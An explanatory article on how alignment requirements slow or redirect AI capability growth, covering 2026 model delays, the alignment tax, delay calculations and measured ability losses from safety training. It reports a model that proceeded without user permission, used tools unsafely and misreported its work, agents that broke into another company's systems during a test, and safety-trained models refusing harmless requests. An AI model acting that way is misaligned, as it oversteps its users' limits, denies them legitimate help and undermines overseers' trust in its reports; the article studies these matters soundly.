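# How alignment requirements slow, speed up or redirect the growth of AI capabilities

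## What an alignment requirement is and where it acts

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers and users intend, and keeping it responsive to human oversight. Capability means what a system can do, such as writing a working program, proving a theorem or completing a long task. An alignment requirement is a condition that a system's behaviour, or the evidence about that behaviour, must meet before training, internal use or release goes ahead. Meeting it takes time and money and can reduce performance, but it can also make the system more useful. Researchers and developers therefore disagree about whether alignment requirements slow the growth of AI capabilities, speed it up or redirect it.

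Such a condition led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026; it announced the decision on 28 September. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less likely than before to leave a task unfinished. But it also continued without asking the user's permission, sometimes used outside tools where doing so could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain called this a trade-off. Training that teaches a model to get past obstacles may also teach it to get past limits. According to Engadget's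 *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the cause of the fault and train again with rewards for correct behaviour.

### Pre-training, post-training and RLHF

Developers build a large language model in two broad steps. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. The result is a base model, which is hard to use because it has not been trained to help users.

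Post-training covers everything that follows, and it shapes both behaviour and skills. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first collects prompts, and people write good answers to some of them for the model to imitate. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score, r. In the usual version, the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

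P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, people should be equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point higher, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. In the last round of training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts far from where it started. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained hard enough on its scores will produce answers that score well without being good.

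Reinforcement learning can also train skill directly. If a developer replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether code passes its tests, the same procedure trains the model to write better code. This makes it difficult to classify post-training work as either alignment or capability work, because a single run may serve both.

### Four stages at which a requirement can act

The earliest stage at which a requirement can act is pre-training. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* puts the delay at six weeks or more, and adds that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January falls short. A delay this early postpones all of the next model's capabilities.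 Requirements can also change what goes into pre-training without changing its date. For example, OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, began with the composition of the pre-training data.

At the post-training stage, an alignment requirement delays the further training that would make an existing model stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer while it set stricter rules for the environment they would run in, and it restarted the main run on 28 August.

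The next stage is internal use, which outsiders see little of. Developers use new models for their own coding and research, often before any customer has access. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. Customers might never notice such a rule, but it delays the developer's own research and therefore its later models.

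OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra acted at the last stage, public release. A hold at this stage changes who can use the capability but does not remove it. It also need not stop a whole product line. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same series, the day after it announced the hold. Progress can therefore be measured by the best system a company has or by the best system the public can buy, and a requirement can affect one without affecting the other.

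### Alignment, misuse and security

Some restrictions on AI models address misuse or security rather than alignment. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra separates two ways a model with strong hacking skills could do serious harm. A malicious person could use it to attack someone, or the model could take unauthorized actions with no malicious person involved. Only the second is a failure of alignment in the sense used here. The first is misuse, and it would remain a danger even if the model faithfully carried out every user's wishes. Security covers protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and the barriers around the computers on which the model trains and runs.

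This distinction affects how to interpret two delays in 2026. OpenAI first slowed GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It acted because of what the model could do, before anyone had shown that the model behaved badly. Amodei gave two reasons for Anthropic's delay, security and alignment. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's October IPO prospectus described a delay of more than a month as a way to strengthen protection against theft of the weights. It would be wrong to attribute all six weeks to alignment, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay alignment caused.

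In practice the categories overlap. Post-training teaches a model both to refuse criminal requests and to respect its user's limits, and a monitor for unauthorized actions may also catch misuse. "Safety requirement" is therefore a useful wider term for all three kinds of protection, of which alignment requirements are one.

### The alignment tax

The extra resources an aligned system needs, and the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one are usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The entry for the term on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI risk, includes money, developer time, extra computation and lost performance. It describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the only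 choices are an unaligned system or none at all. According to the entry, the real tax probably lies somewhere in between. The tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes improves a model, and this gain can be called an alignment bonus.

The idea goes back at least to February 2017, when Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that aligning an advanced AI requires extra code and testing, and that developers cannot always do things the fastest way. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Given the same ideas and computing resources, he expected a responsible project to take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer if that was less. He drew on other kinds of engineering, such as building space probes that nobody can correct after launch. His argument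 was a forecast about systems that did not yet exist, and he did not measure how much extra time it takes to align a language model.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, did much to popularize the word "tax", and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces his treatment of it to an April 2020 talk. The first response he described is to pay the tax, with companies or governments either paying it themselves or coordinating so that a whole group pays it. The second is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding less burdensome ways to align the kinds already in use. OpenAI paid the tax when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If its investigation produces a training method that avoids the fault, the tax on its next model will be lower.

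Jan Leike divided the alignment tax into three kinds in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He wrote it around the end of 2022, when he led alignment work at OpenAI, and took his examples from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company had trained with RLHF to follow instructions.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability against an unaligned baseline. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than its base model on some tests of question answering and translation, though mixing pre-training data into the later training recovered most of the loss. One can also express this tax in computation. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one in order to match the original, the tax is 100%.
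- A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers, computation and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of this did not depend on the size of the model.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time between having a pre-trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" in three, because it could reuse data and code.

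Leike warned against assuming that last improvement will continue, because more capable models will at some point do work that people struggle to evaluate, and the old procedure will then not be enough, however fast it has become. His figures are also nearly four years old and come from one company, so they illustrate the categories better than they measure today's burden.

*Three kinds of competitiveness*, published earlier on the site of the research group AI Impacts, makes almost the same distinctions. It asks whether a safe design can compete on performance, on cost and on date. Its author judged that training advanced systems to hold human values would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost, but poorly on date, because it is hard to get right. A single total would hide these differences.

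### Level, rate and direction

The capability trajectory describes what the best AI systems can do over time. An alignment requirement can change the trajectory's level, rate of growth or direction. Alignment training lowers the level if it makes a model lose a few points on a test. A single six-week delay also lowers the level on any given date, but growth can then continue at its old speed. A wait that applies to every new model recurs with each generation and can slow the rate itself. The direction changes when developers build a different kind of system than they otherwise would have, such as one whose reasoning people can read.

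As models grow or train further, they sometimes gain abilities that smaller models lacked and nobody trained for directly. This is called emergence. A common example is simple arithmetic in a model that has only learned to predict text, though researchers dispute how suddenly such abilities appear. Writers also use the word for the arrival of far more capable AI in general, as in "the emergence of superintelligence". Evidence about emergence in the first sense does not settle questions about the second. Testing a model before and after RLHF can show whether the training brought out or suppressed one ability, but when far more capable AI arrives also depends on computing power, investment and decisions to wait.

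Many people expect alignment requirements to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and some want them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

Others see alignment as a source of capability, since a model that does what people ask is more useful to them. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of a GPT-3 base model with 175 billion, even when the larger model had a few examples to follow. That result concerns usefulness on everyday prompts and does not show that the small model knew more or could solve harder problems.

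A third expectation is that alignment requirements will redirect the growth of capabilities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of major algorithmic advances before it uses them in training. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning, actions or internal activity. Under such a rule, a developer might pass over a powerful method for a weaker one that is easier to monitor, and research would then build on the weaker method.

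These expectations can all be right about different requirements, and the evidence is mixed even within one family of models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorized scope. GPT-6.1 Astra, which followed within weeks, was more persistent and worse at staying within scope.

Measuring the effect of these requirements is even harder, because nobody can observe how fast capabilities would have grown without them. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Requirements may still have slowed that improvement if it would otherwise have been faster. The delays themselves are also poorly documented. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw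 the original November date for pre-training or will see the day it starts.

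## How costs in performance, compute and time become delay

An alignment requirement may lower a model's test score by a few points, use some of a developer's computing power or delay a training run by weeks. These losses are in different units, but one way to compare them is to convert each into the time a developer would need to make up for it. The conversions are calculated from estimated growth rates and don't measure delays that actually happened.

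### Converting points and computing power into time

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a sense of scale, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch puts recent growth in the best score at about 15 points a year. If capability grows by g points a year, a requirement that costs d points sets a developer back by:

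delay in years = d / g

A loss of 3 points is therefore a delay of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. By the same formula, a developer that stops for six weeks loses about 1.7 points, and an 11-day hold means a loss of about 0.5. WPXI reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Compute, or computing power, requires a different formula because it grows by multiplication. Suppose safeguards add an overhead h, so that a developer needs 1 + h times as much compute for the same result. If the compute it can use grows by a factor k each year, the delay is the time until the supply has grown by 1 + h:

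delay in years = ln(1 + h) / ln(k)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch's estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a 20% overhead on all of a developer's compute causes a delay of 0.11 years, or about six weeks. At fourfold growth, the delay is about seven weeks.

This is an upper bound, because real overheads fall on only part of the compute. According to another Epoch estimate in the same paper, 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments. A 20% overhead on the final runs alone would raise total compute use by 2%, a delay of four or five days if the developer can spread the extra compute across its budget. Better algorithms also shorten the delay. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each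 year, as one estimate in the paper suggests, fivefold annual growth in compute has the effect of fifteenfold growth. The delay from a 20% overhead on all compute then drops to about three and a half weeks.

The results also depend on the growth rate, which may have changed recently. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can do little to check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

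Suppose growth rose from 15 test points a year to 28.5. A six-week hold would then lose 3.3 points instead of 1.7, but a 3-point loss would take five or six weeks to make up instead of ten. A developer that is improving quickly therefore has more reason to accept a slightly weaker model than to wait.

### How a cost acts over time

Two requirements that set AI capabilities back equally this year can have very different effects later. A one-off delay, such as Anthropic's postponement of pre-training, makes all later capabilities arrive later by the same amount but doesn't change their rate of growth.

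A permanent diversion of staff or compute slows capability growth. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 people, including leaders of capability work, will join them. If a move like this cut growth from 15 points a year to 13.5, capabilities would be 1.5 points lower after one year than they would otherwise have been, and 4.5 points lower after three.

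The slowdown may be temporary, though. In the models that Cunningham and colleagues use, ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its size. If a developer moved a tenth of its research effort to safety once and then expanded both groups at the old pace, its progress would slow for a while and then return to the earlier rate. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, as the paper assumes, and AI doesn't help with the research, the developer would end up about five weeks behind in algorithms. Growth would stay slower only if the share of effort going to safety kept rising.

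A gate works differently. It limits usable capability to the lesser of what a developer can build, B, and what it can show to be safe, S:

usable capability = min(B, S)

While S is ahead of B, the gate causes little delay beyond the testing itself. Suppose S starts 5 points ahead but grows by 10 points a year while B grows by 15. After one year the two are equal, and from then on usable capability grows at 10 points a year. After three years the developer can build systems 10 points better than any it may use, which is a delay of eight months. At that point, hiring more capability researchers would not raise usable capability, but better safety research would. Amodei has proposed a gate of this kind, which would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, though Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for the thresholds.

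A ban on one method changes the direction of growth. If the next-best method starts 3 points lower and improves just as fast, the ban delays progress by ten weeks. The next-best method might also improve more slowly, or eventually overtake the banned one. The index would reflect any of these changes in speed, but not what the developer gained in exchange. For example, two systems with the same score can differ greatly in how easily people can check their reasoning.

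### Waiting periods when models help to build their successors

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among its principles for legislation. A developer would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

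How much a wait costs depends on how much the newest model helps. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a more capable model makes research more productive, the research finds more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce a more capable model. They ask when this loop would be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even without any growth in staff or compute. The strength of the loop is a product of three responses:

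- how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- how much one more index point raises research effort, which is the least certain of the three
- how much the index rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain

The product exceeds 1 if each index point makes research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5). Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point.

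Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's later findings somewhat support that view. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the other hand, the benefit of each extra point is probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

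Suppose each generation takes six months and adds 7.5 points, or 15 points a year. At 9% a point, compounded, a new generation nearly doubles research productivity, so researchers who have to keep using the old model work at about half the speed. The table compares that case with the extreme case where all progress stops during the wait. All figures are calculated from these assumptions.

| Wait per generation | Delay after four generations, all work stops | Growth per year | Delay after four generations, work at half speed | Growth per year |
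|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 15 points | 0 days | 15 points |
| 14 days | 56 days | 13.9 points | 28 days | 14.4 points |
| 60 days | 240 days | 11.3 points | 120 days | 12.9 points |
| 90 days | 360 days | 10.0 points | 180 days | 12.0 points |

Even if work continues at half speed during each 90-day wait, the developer is about six months behind after four generations and falls further behind with each one after that. The delay is shorter if the fourfold estimate is too high, because the old model is then a better substitute for the new one. It is also shorter if the wait overlaps with testing the developer would have done anyway.

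A fixed wait has a larger effect when generations are shorter. If each generation took three months and no work happened during the wait, a 90-day wait would halve the rate of progress. A developer could not complete more than about four generations a year, however short the rest of the cycle became. The assumption of six months per generation may already be too long. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. But they may not be successive generations, and a rule limited to much more capable models might not cover all of them.

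Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into the mathematics of the loop. He asks whether a small gain in capability grows or shrinks as it passes from one development cycle to the next, and his answer depends on a single number:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below. The length of the cycle, τ, doesn't appear in the formula for R, so a waiting period can slow the amplification but cannot by itself bring R below 1. The rate of amplification approaches ln(R)/τ when research is moving very fast. If R were 1.5 and the cycle took six months, a small lead would double about every 10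 months. Adding a 90-day wait to each cycle would stretch that to about 15 months.

Requirements on the research itself could affect R directly. If a developer rejects AI-written results that it cannot check, a smaller fraction of the benefit survives, which lowers χ and may push R below 1. Feedback can make AGI arrive sooner even without self-amplification. In Burtsev's weakest scenario with feedback, R stays below 1 throughout, but AGI arrives after about 21 years instead of 24. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates.

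### Work that continues during a hold

The figure of 1.7 points for a six-week hold leaves out any useful work done during those weeks. While one large training run is on hold, the developer can still run smaller experiments, and experiments use most of the research compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research makes the delayed run about 13% more efficient. At the estimated 6.5 points per 2.7-fold gain, that adds about 0.8 points, roughly half of what the hold lost. The developer recovers these points only if it can still change the design of the run before the run starts.

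Small experiments can't fully replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress in pre-training had been about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and about 1.5 times a year at small scale, so a hold on the largest runs stops work where progress has been fastest.

Whether a developer later catches up depends partly on R, the strength of the feedback. Burtsev's equation for a small gain also applies to a small setback. If R is below 1 and staff and compute keep growing as planned, the capability lost in a single hold shrinks over later cycles. If R is above 1, the loss grows. Nobody has yet measured R well enough to say whether a six-week hold would matter much in the long run.

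### Index points of unequal value

Treating every index point as equal is also a simplification. METR warns, according to Infobae, that the index it used for Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and think the narrow ones may speed up first. A requirement that lowers a model's score by 2 points in optimizing code could slow later models more than one that lowers it by 2 points elsewhere, even though both losses convert to the same seven-week delay. Later points may also matter more than earlier ones. In the paper's example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

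## Abilities lost in alignment training

Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics, and training it to follow instructions can make it worse at translation. Leike called these losses the performance tax. Researchers have measured them on many models since 2022, and they range from nothing to two-thirds of a model's score on reasoning tests. Much of the difference comes from how developers train the models.

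### Why training one behaviour can damage another

Most of a model's parameters play a part in many abilities, so changing them to improve one behaviour, such as politeness, can alter others, such as translation. At each small step of training, an algorithm adjusts every parameter so that the model does better on the current examples. If those examples are all harmful requests followed by refusals, the algorithm does not check whether the model is getting worse at algebra.

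Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, express the effect of one such step as a formula. In simplified form it is:

reasoning ability lost in one step ≈ −η (g_s · g_r)

Here g_s is the parameter change that would improve safety fastest, g_r is the one that would improve reasoning fastest, and η is the step size. When the two changes point in broadly the same direction, the product g_s · g_r is positive and the safety step also improves reasoning. When they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and reasoning gets worse. Over many steps, these small losses can add up to the loss of an older skill, which researchers call forgetting.

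The damage also depends on how likely the model was to write the new examples itself. Examples written by a person or a different model may be improbable for it, so training has to change the parameters more to make them likely. These larger changes move the model further from the state in which it learned its other skills.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. A cruder rule, such as refusing anything that mentions killing, may fit the training examples as well as the rule the developer intended. A model that learns the cruder rule may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

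### InstructGPT and the pre-training mix

OpenAI documented these losses early, in its work on InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the RLHF mostly on prompts from the company's customers, then used public tests to measure which abilities had declined. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

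| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF alone | After RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading combined with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some scores rose. RLHF alone raised GPT-3's score from 61.4 to 71.1 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But on SQuAD, DROP and translation, the 175-billion-parameter model lost more points than the two smaller versions, so greater size did not protect against this kind of forgetting.

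The last column shows OpenAI's remedy, which it called PPO-ptx. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm, and "ptx" refers to the pre-training text. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

E means an average over many examples, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and z is a passage of pre-training text. π_RL is the model in training, and π_SFT is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, when it had only imitated answers written by people. The objective has three terms:

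- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer.
- The term with β is a penalty for drift. It compares how likely the answer is under the new model and the old one. With β at 0.02, OpenAI's usual setting, an answer that has become ten times as likely costs about 0.05 points of reward.
- The term with γ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pre-training text well. OpenAI set γ to 27.8. When γ is zero, this is RLHF alone.

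Ouyang and colleagues found that the pre-training term was still needed alongside the drift penalty. When they raised the penalty's weight, β, to 100 times its usual value on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the reward fell considerably and the lost scores still did not fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely call for, such as translating French. Pre-training text covers a much wider range.

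Mixing pre-training text into RLHF did not reverse every loss. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, compared with 13.1 after RLHF alone and 15.2 after RLHF with the mix. Even with the mix, training for twice as long pushed the 1.3-billion-parameter model slightly below its GPT-3 baseline on DROP and SQuAD.

Adding the pre-training text roughly doubled the reinforcement learning time. In 2022 this added little to total compute, because the whole reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 1.6% as much compute as pre-training GPT-3. If half of that went to the added text, the overhead was 0.8%, which is a delay of about two days when compute grows fivefold a year. The same doubling would be a much larger overhead for a developer that uses a large share of its compute on reinforcement learning.

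### Averaging the old and new weights

Many developers start from someone else's open model and often cannot get its training data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, therefore compared ways to limit the loss of abilities without that data. They worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In their version of RLHF, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model is trained on the chosen answers. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while scores for common-sense question answering rose at first and then fell.

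Stopping training early helped, and so did penalizing changes to the weights, but each of these remedies also reduced the reward. The best results came from something much simpler, which was to average the weights of the two models:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before RLHF + α × weights after RLHF

A developer can try different values of α between 0 and 1 without retraining the model. At almost every level of reward, the averaged model kept more of its old abilities than models that used the other remedies. Averaging also beat replaying pre-training text on two of three tests, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that replay did poorly because even that much text was only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data.

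Their explanation for why averaging works is that the network's early layers handle basic features, such as the meanings of words, which both the old skills and the new behaviour use. The two models have learned partly different features, and the average can draw on both sets. In line with this, averaging only the early layers improved both the reward and the test scores.

Lin and colleagues then let the averaging ratio differ between the early, middle and late layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open model that its developers had already aligned, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged better than its own also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and the researchers say that their method does not fully eliminate the loss of abilities.

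### Exam scores, confidence and variety

RLHF did not seem to lower GPT-4's exam performance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pre-training.

The same report describes a loss of calibration, which average exam scores do not measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The base model was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Users who rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check are then worse off, even though the model gets just as many answers right.

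The RLHF objective helps to explain this. Pre-training rewards a model for giving each possible continuation a probability that matches how often it really occurs. RLHF rewards it for writing whichever answer scores highest. Without the pre-training term, if training continued until the objective could rise no further, the probability of each answer would be proportional to:

old probability × e^(r/β)

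Suppose the old model was equally likely to write answer A or answer B, and the reward model scores A just 0.1 points higher. The formula that links reward scores to preferences predicts that people would choose A about 52% of the time. With β at 0.02, the fully trained model would write A more than 99% of the time. Real training may stop well before this point, but it still makes the model more certain and its answers less varied.

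An old experiment by Ouyang and colleagues gives limited evidence on whether alignment training reduces variety. They showed models pairs of sentences from a test of social bias and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two. When a prompt asked for respectful answers, GPT-3's choices were on average about as uneven as a 93-to-7 split, and InstructGPT's were about as uneven as a 96-to-4 split. Without that prompt, RLHF alone still made the choices more one-sided, but a version also trained on pre-training text divided its probability as evenly as GPT-3. Mixing in pre-training text may therefore preserve some variety as well as test scores. However, a choice between two fixed sentences reveals little about how many different stories or research ideas a model would produce.

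Less varied outputs can make a model less capable when people sample it many times. If a developer asks for 100 attempts at a proof and keeps any that works, near-identical attempts add little to the first one. A test that allows only one attempt would not show this loss.

### Safety training in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, showed larger losses on ordinary tests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Each had 32 billion parameters, and all were built on the same Qwen model. The researchers fine-tuned each model, training it further to imitate a chosen set of 1,000 safe responses over five passes.

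They tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the model's working is always a single sentence saying that it should not answer, followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, it reasons at length about the request first. The researchers then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new requests. These are the results for their main model, s1.1-32B:

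| Version | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's score by 31 points, leaving it weaker than before its reasoning training. This took about ten minutes on eight processors. Training with SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and eliminated only about half of the harmful answers. The earlier reasoning training had also made the model forget some of its safety training, more than tripling the rate of harmful answers.

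The other two models also lost ability, but the loss was not proportional to the gain in safety. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The same training lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points and made it no safer. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang and colleagues suggested that familiar training text does less damage.

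Some of the lost ability may have been suppressed rather than erased. A model trained to think for one sentence and then refuse might cut its working short on a mathematics problem that it could still solve. Test scores alone cannot distinguish suppression from erasure. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the AIME test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. Huang and colleagues used an automatic classifier to determine what counted as harmful. One of their examples of a harmful request is for a Spanish swear word, so some of the measured safety gain may have little to do with serious harm.

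### Attempts to remove the loss

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether unfamiliar text causes the damage. They asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and refusals in the safety training examples in its own words. Where a rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they restored the original text. They then fine-tuned the model on the result in the usual way.

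Their main model was s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and 38.3 on three safety tests before any safety training. They tried three sets of safety examples:

| Safety examples | Reasoning after training on originals | Reasoning after training on rewrites | Safety after training on originals | Safety after training on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
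| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the lost reasoning score with DirectRefusal, but only a fifth with STAR-1. In every case the model remained at least 9 points below its starting score. Rewriting also made the model somewhat less safe. After DirectRefusal training, the model resisted 98.8% of the attacks in one collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), but with the rewritten examples it resisted only 91.2%.

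Even so, the experiments support the explanation. Xie and colleagues found that models that had drifted further from their original distribution lost more reasoning ability. They also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already distinguish harmful requests and needed only a few examples to start refusing them. If so, training on 1,000 examples five times over may do a lot of unnecessary damage.

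Sun and colleagues changed the training method as well as the data. They define the safety tax on reasoning as:

tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after)

By this definition the tax is zero if reasoning improves. Their method, SAVeR², begins with a short round of imitation and continues with reinforcement learning. It rewards a model for recognizing a harmful request in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, reaching a conclusion consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful safe advice. The same run includes mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. When the safety and reasoning changes conflict, the method removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning:

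corrected g_s = g_s − min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² × g_r

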